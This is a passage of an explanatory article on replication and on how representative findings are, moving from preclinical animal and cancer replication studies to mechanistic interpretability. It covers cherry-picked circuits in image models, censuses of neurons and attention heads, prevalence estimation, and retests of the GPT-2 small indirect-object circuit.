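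For 97 of those effects, the original paper had claimed a positive result and given numbers that the team could compare. The median effect size fell 85%, from 2.96 standard deviations to 0.43, and 94 of the 97 effects shrank. In the original direction, 43% of the replications were significant, compared with about 87% expected if the original results had been accurate.

Animal experiments did worse, with only 3 of 25 effects (12%) reaching significance in the original direction. Their effects shrank by about the same proportion as those in other experiments, but were smaller to begin with. The original papers reported random assignment for only one of the 15 animal experiments, and blinding for none.

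The project completed only about a quarter of the 193 experiments it had planned to repeat. One obstacle was that the data needed to calculate effect sizes and power were public for only four of the 193, according to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021). The experiments the team repeated may have been either more reliable or less reliable than the rest.

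The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative drew a random sample of the country's life sciences papers instead of picking prominent ones. It chose 60 experiments using one of three common methods: a test on cultured cells, a measurement of gene activity, or a maze that tests anxiety in rodents. It assigned each experiment to three laboratories and did not tell them the original result. eLife's *Reproducibility*, an interview with the coordinators, gives the first results, from 2025. Between 15% and 45% of 47 experiments replicated, depending on which of five criteria the team applied.

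The team later found errors in its data, and the corrected range is 20 to 44% of 45 experiments. The median difference between the two groups was 80% in the original experiments and 8% in the replications. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the team had chosen only experiments with significant results.

### Several laboratories at once

Researchers can also build the retest into the original study by having several laboratories run it to a shared plan. In *A systematic assessment of preclinical multilaboratory studies*, Hunniford, Grudniewicz and colleagues (2023) found only 16 such animal studies, typically with four laboratories and 111 animals. They matched these with 100 single-laboratory studies of the same treatments for the same diseases. The effects in the single-laboratory studies were larger by 0.72 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 1).

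The number of laboratories may not be the whole reason. The multi-laboratory studies also took more precautions against bias, such as random assignment and blinding, and they may be harder to leave unpublished because so many people know about them.

In *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018) used simulations based on 440 animal studies of 13 treatments to isolate the effect of using more laboratories. Spreading the same number of animals over two to four laboratories made a study's margin of error include the true effect more often, by up to 42 percentage points. Adding animals in a single laboratory made it include the true effect less often. A laboratory that keeps its strain, food and handling constant measures the effect under those conditions, and adding animals narrows the margin of error around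 a result that may not apply elsewhere.

The Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network (SPAN) used this approach on stroke, the field in which 500 treatments had reportedly helped animals. *A multi-laboratory preclinical trial in rodents to assess treatment candidates* (2023) describes its first trial, a randomised, blinded study of 2,615 rodents in six laboratories, with rules set in advance for dropping treatments that were not working. *Evolving Clinical–Translational Investigations of Cerebroprotection in Ischemic Stroke* lists the six treatments: uric acid, four other drugs, and remote ischemic conditioning, in which researchers briefly cut off the blood supply to a limb. The animals included young, healthy mice, old mice, and mice with conditions such as diabetes and obesity.

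NeuroNews' *Uric acid-based neuroprotective agent demonstrates promise in large animal study* reports that analysts checked the results after each quarter of the animals had been enrolled. The main outcome was a test of movement and sensation 28 days after treatment. Only uric acid lasted through all four stages, but it showed no benefit on the secondary outcomes. Medical Xpress' *Research team describes new preclinical system to better turn lab discoveries* (2023) reports that the investigators wanted more animal studies before any trial in patients. A review of earlier rat experiments had found that uric acid shrank infarcts, but *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* notes that many of those experiments were of low quality and that the review found significant publication bias.

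Multi-laboratory trials can also disagree with each other. SPAN dropped remote ischemic conditioning, but *Multicenter Translational Trial of Remote Ischemic Conditioning in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, a seven-laboratory trial of 164 rodents, found that it worked, with good outcomes in 55% of treated animals and 36% of controls. The trial measured outcomes after 48 hours, so one possible explanation for the disagreement is that the benefit is real but fades.

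### Weak retests and changed conditions

Researchers whose findings fail a retest can reply that the retest was too small to detect the effect or changed something important. Either reply can be right, but they explain some of the failures above much better than others.

Low power cannot explain the ALS results unless the true effects were much smaller than the published ones. It better explains some of the Brazilian failures, because measurements varied more in the replications than in the original experiments, which left many replications with less power than planned. Even among the 35 experiments with adequate power, only 26 to 38% replicated.

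Scott's team used the same mouse strain as the published ALS studies, and nearly all the mice came from the same breeding colony. Some details differed, although the abstract says that the retests used the published routes and doses. The methods section gives a minocycline dose of about 400 mg per kilogram per day, while the published study with the largest effect used 50. Thalidomide treatment began when the mice were 30 days old in the original study and 50 days old in the retest. Differences like these could explain one or two of the failures, but it is much less likely that each of the eight drugs failed for a separate reason of this kind.

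In the cancer project, the replications differed from the original experiments in many small ways that expert reviewers had judged unimportant. Errington and colleagues accept that some of these differences may have mattered, but warn that an explanation proposed after a failed replication is only a hypothesis until someone tests it. Random differences between laboratories should strengthen some effects and weaken others, yet 94 of 97 became smaller. Changed conditions could produce this pattern if the original researchers had settled on the conditions in which the effect looked strongest. Their results might then be accurate for those conditions, but readers would be wrong to expect the same effect under other conditions.

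The Brazilian results give the most support to the idea that conditions matter. Laboratories that did not know the original result and had no reason to prefer one answer often disagreed substantially with one another. They disagreed even more with the original papers, which suggests that differences between laboratories explain only part of the shrinkage.

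## Image-model circuits: chosen examples and complete counts

Critics of circuit research have mostly asked how typical the published cases are, and they raised this question early on about networks that recognise images. Retesting a published effect shows whether the reported effect was too large, but it doesn't answer that question.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying image models one neuron at a time, as biologists study cells. Their examples came from InceptionV1, a Google network that sorts photographs into categories. Each of its neurons takes in a patch of the image and outputs a number, which is high when the patch contains the feature the neuron responds to.

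Olah and colleagues made three claims. The first was that networks consist of features, patterns of activity that each stand for something recognisable, such as a curve or a floppy ear. The second was that the connections between features form circuits that people can understand. The third, which they called universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They labelled all three claims speculative and compared them with Theodor Schwann's three 1839 claims about cells, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

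### Curves, cars and dogs

The best-tested example was a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron prefers a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Olah and colleagues summarised seven kinds of evidence that these neurons really detect curves:

- When they generated images to excite the neurons as much as possible, they got curves.
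- The photographs that excited the neurons most contained curves in the expected orientation.
- Artificial curves excited them too, while straight lines and sharp corners did not do so strongly.
- When they rotated an image, one neuron faded and the neuron for the next orientation took over.
- The connections into each neuron spell out a way of detecting curves. Earlier curve detectors with a similar orientation excite it, and those with the opposite orientation inhibit it.
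- The later neurons that use its output respond to things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
- When they set the connections by hand, using only their account of the mechanism, the result behaved much like the original.

The handmade copy is the most demanding of these tests because a copy built from a badly mistaken account of the mechanism would be unlikely to work.

The car detector got a much shorter treatment. This middle-layer neuron responds to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues inferred this from the connections and did not report a similar set of tests. They also described a circuit that handles dog heads facing left and right along separate paths, but left for a later article the work of testing it by editing the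 connections.

As evidence of universality, they showed curve detectors in four networks, along with neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and coarse detail on the other. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and said they could not tell whether such low-level features were the exception or the rule. *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up, reports that every vision model the team had explored in detail contained curve detectors. That is decent evidence that they are common in image models, but it has no bearing on how common the car circuit is.

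Olah and colleagues hand-picked their examples and did not claim otherwise. They called the examples illustrative and said they found the dog circuit particularly interesting. They also included an unfavourable example, a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and warned that readers might otherwise get "an overly rosy picture". The team found some of its examples without looking for them. Biologists had already found curve detectors in animals, but *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) explains that the detectors for fine and coarse detail were a surprise.

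But in the essay, Olah and colleagues also wrote that after thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they had come to believe that the typical neuron, or in some cases a combination of neurons, is understandable. That may be true, but it is a claim about prevalence, and a handful of chosen examples can't establish it. Olah and colleagues gave no count. Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Thread* that InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons.

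### The charge of cherry-picking

In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Räuker and colleagues (2022) call cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". They accept that hand-picked examples can illustrate a method or give a specific insight, but they object that many papers also use them to evaluate the method, which leads readers to overestimate how well it works. They cite a dozen papers showing that certain methods tend to do well on only a fraction of examples.

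They also describe a slower harm. If researchers judge methods by their best results, the field will favour methods that explain simple parts of a network very clearly and complex parts not at all. Some features are probably easier for people to understand than others, so a method could keep producing excellent examples without getting closer to explaining the rest of the network.

Stephen Casper, a co-author of the survey, later made the same criticism of *Zoom In* by name. A large network contains a huge number of possible subnetworks. In Casper's view, Olah and colleagues picked a few, made no correction for how many others they could have picked, and then told a story about how each one works. Casper also compared the polished images in an earlier paper from the same line of work with random ones from a public collection, and found the random ones much harder to describe. Casper similarly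 criticized papers on circuits in language models for not explaining how they had chosen their tasks, which Casper thought could amount to p-hacking.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that researchers deliberately chose tasks that are simple to define and study, which gives a misleading impression of how hard it would be to find a circuit for an arbitrary task. It calls this "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. Attempts to find circuits for arbitrary tasks have gone less well.

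The missing correction is a serious problem for any example that rests on one kind of evidence. Suppose a single test wrongly passes 5% of neurons that have no clear role. If none of the 10,000 neurons had a clear role, the test would still pass about 500, which is more than enough examples for an essay. The problem is minor for the curve detectors, because chance is very unlikely to produce a whole family of neurons that covers every orientation and that researchers can rebuild by hand. Casper concedes that later work on curve detectors left little room for doubt. The car circuit is more likely to be a chance finding, because readers have only the connections and the story to judge it by.

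A similar worry applies to circuits that researchers find by deletion. Casper points out that removing connections from a network, without any ordinary training, can be enough to make the remaining network perform a task. So a subnetwork that performs a task well may not be the one the full network uses for it.

A clear example can also be a poor guide to the rest of the network. *Position* gives the example of neurons that respond to a single category of image. These once looked like a promising way to understand networks, but they turned out to be a side effect of training and of little use for explaining networks that perform well.

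### Hooke's drawings

Olah and colleagues wrote that some people in the field worried that their work was too qualitative to count as science, and replied that the discovery of cells was qualitative as well. Microscopes had languished for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a collection of his drawings of what he had seen through one. On this view, a young science first needs careful descriptions of particular things, and researchers can't agree on benchmarks before they know what they are studying.

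They added that claims about circuits are easy to test because circuits are so small. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing one of its connections. But they acknowledged that such a claim covers much less than a claim about the whole model's behaviour.

This is a good defence of detailed case studies, and Casper also wants exploratory work to continue, but the argument gives weaker support to the claim about the typical neuron. Hooke needed only one good specimen to show that cells exist. To support Schwann's claim that all living things are made of cells, people had to examine many kinds of organism, including ones not selected for making a good drawing.

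### Every neuron in the first five layers

Olah's team began that kind of survey later in 2020 by sorting all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families, such as line detectors and texture detectors. Readers could click on any neuron to see its strongest connections, a feature the team offered to anyone concerned about cherry-picking.

According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, 85% of the neurons in the first layer belong to two simple families, one responding to edges at a particular angle and the other to contrasts of colour. About 15% fit neither. By the fifth layer, the team was finding many neurons that responded to something more complex than simple shapes but not to any particular object, and it had no short description for them.

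These percentages measure how many neurons the team sorted into families, not how many it understood. The team called the families ad hoc and said it had low confidence in some of them. A few neurons are the subject of whole articles, but the team spent only a few minutes on many others. The inventory also covers only about a tenth of the network, and the team began with the early layers partly because they are the easiest to study. The inventory therefore provides little information about the deeper layers, where the car and dog circuits are.

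A complete list of neurons can also miss features. Gorton (2024) studied the same early layers with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that splits a model's activity into many features, few of them active at once. This revealed more curve detectors, filling gaps in the family the team had found by studying neurons individually. These features are spread over several neurons, so a list of individual neurons leaves them out. Gorton shows examples of the new features but does not systematically defend the general trend, so they too show only that such features exist.

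### Every attention head in a language model

Language models have fewer attention heads than neurons, so a full count is more practical. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They trained an SAE on each attention layer and, for every head, listed the ten features it contributed to most. Krzyzanowski then read each list to see whether the features had anything in common.

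| What the ten features had in common | Heads | Share of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten related | 14 | 9.7% |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| More mixed than that | 118 | 81.9% |

Only the 14 heads in the first row looked as though they might have a single role, so the team's headline estimate is that at least 90% of the heads do several unrelated things. They looked more closely at one of these, a head in layer 10 that seemed both to copy numbers and to complete web addresses. When they ablated it, the model got noticeably worse at both.

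The method also found the roles of several heads that other researchers had already described, and Krzyzanowski mostly didn't know which heads those were. In layers 5 and 6, however, it recovered only two of the three known induction heads, which continue a sequence the model has already seen. The team spent little time on each head and warned that ten features is a small number. A head whose ten features all match may have other roles further down the list, and a head that looks mixed may have a single role too abstract for the annotator to spot.

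The result still matters for hand-picked circuits, because a researcher who finds a head that contributes to one task and names it after that task has probably described only one of its functions.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model from Anthropic. An earlier study had described one of the model's heads as measuring the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, the head also links the two parts of a year such as 1776, which the model reads as "1" and "776", and joins the pieces of long words. Luger and colleagues say they picked this head because its behaviours separated cleanly, and that it is about as clean an example as they have found.

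Another head that Luger and colleagues studied shows how much the choice of prompts can matter. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. A paper could easily have reported only this result. When they went back to ordinary text with this pattern in mind, some of the examples had nothing to do with places, and many others were hard to classify. They concluded that they understood only part of what the head does.

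In the largest recent count, *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured all 1,024 attention heads of the language model Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. At each position in the text, a head divides its attention among the tokens so far. Oskin sorted this attention into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier occurrence of the current one. Sixty percent of the attention went to "sinks", tokens that a head seems to attend to when it has nothing to contribute. Excluding sinks, the twelve operations covered 82.7% of the attention.

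The 82.7% figure explains less than it seems to, because Oskin's categories mostly record where attention lands. The largest category, at 18.4%, covers any content word at least 65 tokens back that fits no narrower category, whatever the head does with it. The census is more informative about how small a part the famous mechanisms play. Induction and copying together accounted for 5.9% of the attention that did not go to sinks.

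*Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) works in the opposite direction, starting with eight chosen reasoning functions and looking for the heads that matter to each. It finds only a few heads per function in several models. This answers a different question from Oskin's, because the search can't show what all the other heads do.

### Neurons drawn at random

A full count is expensive, and a random sample can stand in for one. Researchers who want to report prevalence this way have to do four things:

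1. State the population, such as all the neurons in certain layers or all the prompts in a collection.
2. Draw cases from it at random.
3. Decide what will count as a success before looking at the results.
4. Report the failures along with the successes.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, did this for nine image models, including InceptionV1, which they call GoogLeNet. They drew 84 neurons from each model by picking a layer at random and then a neuron within it, so that the large later layers would not dominate the sample.

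They measured how understandable each neuron was by testing more than 1,900 online participants. A participant saw nine images that excited the neuron strongly and nine that excited it very little, then chose which of two new images excited it more. Guessing would give the right answer half the time.

Participants answered correctly about 80% of the time when the reference images were real photographs, and accuracy was similar for all nine models. The newer models were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet. Generated images, the kind used throughout *Zoom In*, helped less than photographs did in every model.

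This result, from neurons that nobody hand-picked, gives some support to the belief that ordinary neurons respond to something people can recognise. But the 80% comes from the easiest version of the test, in which the two new images were among those that excited the neuron most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme images, performance fell sharply. Participants could often recognise what excited a neuron most but had a poor idea of how it responded to other images. They also didn't have to explain how the network computes anything, so the study gives no evidence about how often researchers could find a readable circuit.

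### From successes to prevalence

Even with a random sample, the share of successes is not quite the prevalence, because any test makes mistakes. Let *a* be the false-positive rate, the share of cases without the mechanism that the test wrongly passes. Let *s* be the sensitivity, the share of cases with the mechanism that it correctly passes. If the prevalence is *p*, successes come from both groups:

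observed rate = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *a*

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (observed rate − *a*) ÷ (*s* − *a*)

Take the invented team that tried 200 prompts and found a clear mechanism in 50 of them, an observed rate of 25%. (The number is not far-fetched, since Anthropic's researchers reported a success rate of about a quarter for their attribution graphs, diagrams of how a model got from one prompt to one output.) Suppose this time that the team drew the prompts at random, and that its test has a false-positive rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 80%:

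*p* = (0.25 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) ≈ 0.27

The mechanism is present in about 53 of the 200 prompts. The test passes 43 of these and misses the other 10 or 11. It also passes about 7 of the 147 prompts that lack the mechanism, so 50 prompts pass in total.

Chance in the draw adds uncertainty. The 95% interval for the observed rate runs from about 19% to 31%, and putting those two figures through the formula gives a prevalence of roughly 19% to 35%. That interval treats *a* and *s* as known, and in practice they are the weakest part of the calculation:

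| False-positive rate (*a*) | Sensitivity (*s*) | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 21% |
| 5% | 80% | 27% |
| 5% | 50% | 44% |
| 15% | 80% | 15% |
| 20% | 80% | 8% |

A team can estimate its method's sensitivity by running it on networks with a planted mechanism, and its false-positive rate by running it on cases where the mechanism is absent. The second test is worth doing because researchers have found meaningful-looking correlations even in untrained networks. If the method reports the mechanism in 25% of the cases where it is absent, the team's 50 successes are no evidence of the mechanism.

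Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, developed a version of this calculation for psychology and neuroscience, where researchers usually average over participants and test whether the average differs from zero. Ince and colleagues propose testing each participant separately and then estimating what share of the population would test positive. In one of their simulations, the true average was zero because positive effects in some people cancelled out negative effects in others, yet 32 of 50 participants had a significant result. Allowing for a 5% false-positive rate, they estimated a prevalence of 62%, with an interval from 47% to 76%.

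Their formula has no term for sensitivity. It estimates how many members of the population would give a true positive result in the same experiment. They say this is not the share who have the effect, because some effects will be too small for the test to detect. For the 200 prompts, their formula gives the 21% in the table's first row. A team that doesn't know its test's sensitivity can report that figure, as long as it describes the figure correctly.

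Ince and colleagues suggest using the method on neurons in animal brains, and *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* says it applies directly to deep neural networks. The method also lets researchers with only a few cases say something about a population, which they would otherwise have to avoid.

The cases have to be drawn at random, though, because no value of *a* or *s* can correct for hand-picking. If the true success rate were below 74%, ten random prompts would all succeed less than 5% of the time. A perfect score should make readers a little suspicious when the test is imperfect, because even if every prompt had the mechanism, a test with 80% sensitivity would detect it in all ten only about 11% of the time.

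A more typical random sample would look much less impressive. A team that drew ten prompts at random and succeeded with three could say only that the success rate is probably between 7% and 65%. That range is wide, but it excludes the near-perfect success rate that ten chosen diagrams would suggest.

### What to count

Researchers can list every neuron or attention head in a model, but nobody has a list of its behaviours. Researchers could draw passages at random from ordinary text and try to explain the model's next word in each, but such a sample would contain few examples of anything rare. Luger and colleagues studied a head that an earlier study had linked to answering multiple-choice questions, and found no such questions among the passages that activated it most. A sample of exam questions would have given a very different picture of the same head. Neither ordinary text nor exam questions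 are the correct population to sample, so a prevalence figure means little unless the team says which it used.

The same problem arises with models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) asks what it would mean for two models to have the "same" circuit. *Position* cites work by Rivière and Trott on the attention heads that help a model distinguish different senses of a word. The most important of these heads are in different layers in copies of a model trained from different random starting points. The circuit's prevalence across those copies is low if it has to be in the same layer to count as the same circuit, but could be much higher if it only has to do the same job.

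Whether someone "understands" a component is also a matter of judgement, and that judgement can greatly change the results of a count like Oskin's census. When Oskin used twelve operations as categories, only one of the 1,024 heads was nearly pure, meaning almost all of its attention went to a single operation. When Oskin merged the twelve into four broad families, 191 heads were nearly pure, all of them reading nearby text. Both counts use the same measurements, and either is defensible.

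Reporting how much of a component's effect an explanation covers lets readers judge whether that is enough, instead of giving them a yes-or-no verdict. *Copy Suppression* does this for a head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from wrongly repeating earlier words. The explanation accounts for 76.9% of the head's impact, measured across the full range of the model's training text rather than on one task. Circuits are harder to score in this way because they are less stable. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), swapping the examples that define a behaviour for equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, so a success with one set of examples might have been a failure with another.

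Prevalence doesn't measure importance either. In Mistral-7B, Oskin identified 16 heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and read from it. Copying the word that followed that occurrence predicted the model's next word better than any rule Oskin built without using attention. These heads are fewer than 2% of the total, so a random sample of 50 heads would probably have included at most one. Researchers who want to know what matters most to a model's output have good reason to look for such heads, as long as they don't present them as typical.

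The seven tests of the curve detectors took far more work than the inventory, which gave many neurons only a few minutes each, and no team could run tests that thorough on all 10,000 neurons. A modest random sample takes much less work. If a team examined 50 random prompts and had a success rate of 25%, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a mechanism that appears in a quarter of prompts from one that appears in most of them. The team could still use its ten clearest cases as illustrations.

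## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small: one finding, many retests

A random sample can show how common a mechanism is, but researchers have to retest a particular published circuit to find out whether it is right. They have done this most often with the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), where Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The expected next word is "Mary".

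John is the subject and Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject in 99.3% of 100,000 test sentences.

Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because a simple procedure solves it: list the names so far, cross out any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. They compared their approach to biologists' use of model organisms, in which detailed knowledge of one species helps explain others. As far as they knew, theirs was the most detailed account yet of how a language model carries out a natural task from start to finish.

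### Twenty-six attention heads

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which the team sorted into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about each word to the word after it |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", find the word after the first one |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
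| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the main name movers stop working |

The process starts at the second "John", where the duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and record its position. The induction heads get the same information indirectly, from what the previous token heads copied to the word after the first "John". At the end of the sentence, the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) read this information. Their output makes the name movers attend less to "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it.

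The team found these heads in the opposite order, tracing back from the output. It also checked some of the roles separately. For example, it calculated what each name mover would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Surprisingly, when the team ablated all three name movers, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

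To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates with gaps for names, places and objects, and filled them from a list of 100 first names and short lists of common words. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences that had three different names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. The full model scored the right name above the wrong one by an average margin of 3.56, and the circuit's margin was within 0.46 of that:

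faithfulness = (3.56 − 0.46) ÷ 3.56 ≈ 87%

The team left the MLP blocks intact throughout, so the 87% measures how well the circuit accounts for what the attention heads contribute. But ablating every MLP block after the first layer made the model unable to do the task.

Wang and colleagues also reported results that counted against their circuit. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative heads, among others, was about as faithful as the full 26. They then ran a stricter test of whether the circuit was complete. If it includes everything the model uses, ablating some of its heads should damage the circuit alone as much as the full model. This held for heads picked at random, but when they searched for sets of heads that would fail the test, they found gaps between the circuit and the model as large as 3.09, most of the original margin of 3.56.

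On the other hand, a prediction based on the account came true. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate stayed below 1%. The researchers admitted that someone could have thought of this test without knowing about the circuit.

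### What the 87% depends on

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the faithfulness test with small changes that a careful researcher might have made.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate individual connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Insert outputs from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
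| Ignore which word each head acts at | Lower |
| Compute the average from more sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that name the subject first | Higher than with the indirect object first |
| Work out a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

An invented example shows why the last change matters. Suppose the full model's margins on two sentences are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Comparing the average margins gives 2.0 ÷ 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. When the full model's margin on a sentence is close to zero, that sentence's percentage can be enormous, and Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands.

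A score above 100% means that the circuit gives the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model does, which is a mismatch with the model and not a better result. Something outside the circuit must be reducing that advantage. The version of the test that best matches Wang and colleagues' claim uses specific connections at specific words, and its median score was well above 100%.

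Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, rather than that one version is correct and the rest are wrong. Replacing a head's output with an average over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Replacing the output with zero removes that information too, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the model output a name at all.

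Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on tiny models that researchers had built from known programs, so the correct circuit was known. In one model, one connection carried only the positions of the words. It belongs in the circuit if ablation means setting outputs to zero, but not if it means inserting outputs from another prompt, because the positions are the same in both prompts. Earlier researchers had found that three automated search methods all made mistakes on these models. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same type of ablation as the search, all three methods could recover it perfectly.

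The seven earlier studies they reviewed each used a different combination of settings, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. A reader who sees only "87%" doesn't know which settings produced it.

### Strict tests and random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, defined three criteria for an ideal circuit and tested six published circuits against them. An ideal circuit should outperform the full model about as often as the full model outperforms it. When the circuit is removed, the performance of the rest of the model should be unrelated to that of the full model. The circuit should contain no unnecessary connections.

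Two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand passed all three tests. Of the two circuits from toy models, the one for continuing repeated sequences passed two tests, and the one for completing the documentation of Python code passed one. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, the indirect-object circuit and one that handles sentences about ranges of years, passed none.

These failures are less damaging than they sound. A circuit that reproduces only 87% of the model's margin will probably lose to the full model more often than it wins, so the first failure adds little to what Wang and colleagues already reported. The third is more informative, because Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the circuit's connections with little effect on faithfulness. Some of those connections may belong to the backup heads, which do little unless the main name movers are missing. Wang and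 colleagues used an easier test than Shi and colleagues did, since they counted a head as necessary if it mattered once certain others were gone.

Shi and colleagues also compared the circuit with random ones. It was more faithful than at least 90% of them, even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections. Removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. This is good evidence that Wang and colleagues had found parts of the model that matter for the task.

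### Kisses, necklaces and a second Mary

A circuit can match the full model well on average and still fail on some sentences. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst failures. They paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, making a million pairs. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the ordinary prompt while everything outside it received outputs from the corrupted prompt. They measured how far the circuit's predictions diverged from the full model's using KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical.

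The average divergence was 5.15 and the worst was 14.64. For the circuit that handles years, the figures were 2.09 and 5.31. If the full model were certain of "Mary", a divergence of 5.15 would mean the circuit gave "Mary" a probability of about 0.6%.

Many of the worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. This is a guess based on a pattern in the results, and the dataset contained only eight different objects.

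Their test is also harsh. The two prompts in a pair could differ in place and object as well as names, so the rest of the model was often processing a different scene. The divergence also covers every possible next word, while Wang and colleagues measured only the choice between two names. A circuit could rank "Mary" above "John" every time and still score badly. The results are therefore better evidence that the circuit doesn't account for all of the model's output on these sentences than that it gets the names wrong.

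Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the three-step procedure more directly in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They added a second mention of Mary by putting "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to". Both names now appear twice, so crossing out repeated names leaves none. GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" about 89% of the time. They ran 200 sentences of each kind through the full model and through the original circuit.

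| Sentences | Full model's margin | Circuit's margin | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit did much better than the full model on sentences where the circuit's own procedure should have failed. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way the circuit was tested. In the original sentences only "John" is repeated, so the circuit includes a path to the duplicate token heads only from the second "John". The test ablates everything outside the circuit, which cuts these heads off from the second "Mary". They can then detect only one repeated name, which is always the wrong answer. In the full model, several of the heads involved attend about equally to both names.

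They then searched for new circuits using the altered sentences, and found the same 26 heads each time. The circuit for two Marys needed ten extra connections and the circuit for three needed twenty, with faithfulness of 77% and 78%. This is some of the best evidence for the original finding, though the search used the same method as before and the sentences closely resembled the old ones.

The model's procedure also turned out to be messier than the three steps. The order of the names mattered, which "cross out the repeated name" would not lead anyone to expect. The model did better on the altered sentences when "Mary" came first, and one of the previous token heads attended mostly to whichever name appeared first.

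### One task, 15,840 analyses

These retests mostly took the published circuit as given. Mahale's August 2026 study, described earlier, used the same task and model to find out what circuits other researchers might have reported. Because European Union rules require companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems, Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would file compatible descriptions.

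The study varied seven things: the search method, the type of ablation, the way of corrupting prompts, the scoring measure, the threshold for circuit size, the prompt wording, and the random sample of prompts. Before the main run, Mahale preregistered the plan in a timestamped commit to a public repository. Mahale also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome, and set 20% as the level of disagreement that would count as a problem.

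The plan covered 18,480 combinations. One of the seven search methods crashed every time because of a software bug, which left 15,840. More than half of these produced no circuit that met the threshold, leaving 7,561 circuits.

The circuits led to nine different statements about where the work happens and how widely it is spread. If *N* circuits produce the nine statements *n*₁, *n*₂, ... *n*₉ times, the chance that two circuits picked at random disagree is:

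disagreement = 1 − [*n*₁(*n*₁ − 1) + ... + *n*₉(*n*₉ − 1)] ÷ [*N*(*N* − 1)]

With nine statements, disagreement can't go much above 89%, so Mahale's figure of 73.2% is not far below the maximum. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their combined connections. Standardising the scoring measure, the most influential choice, still left 59% disagreement, and standardising any other single choice left at least 70%.

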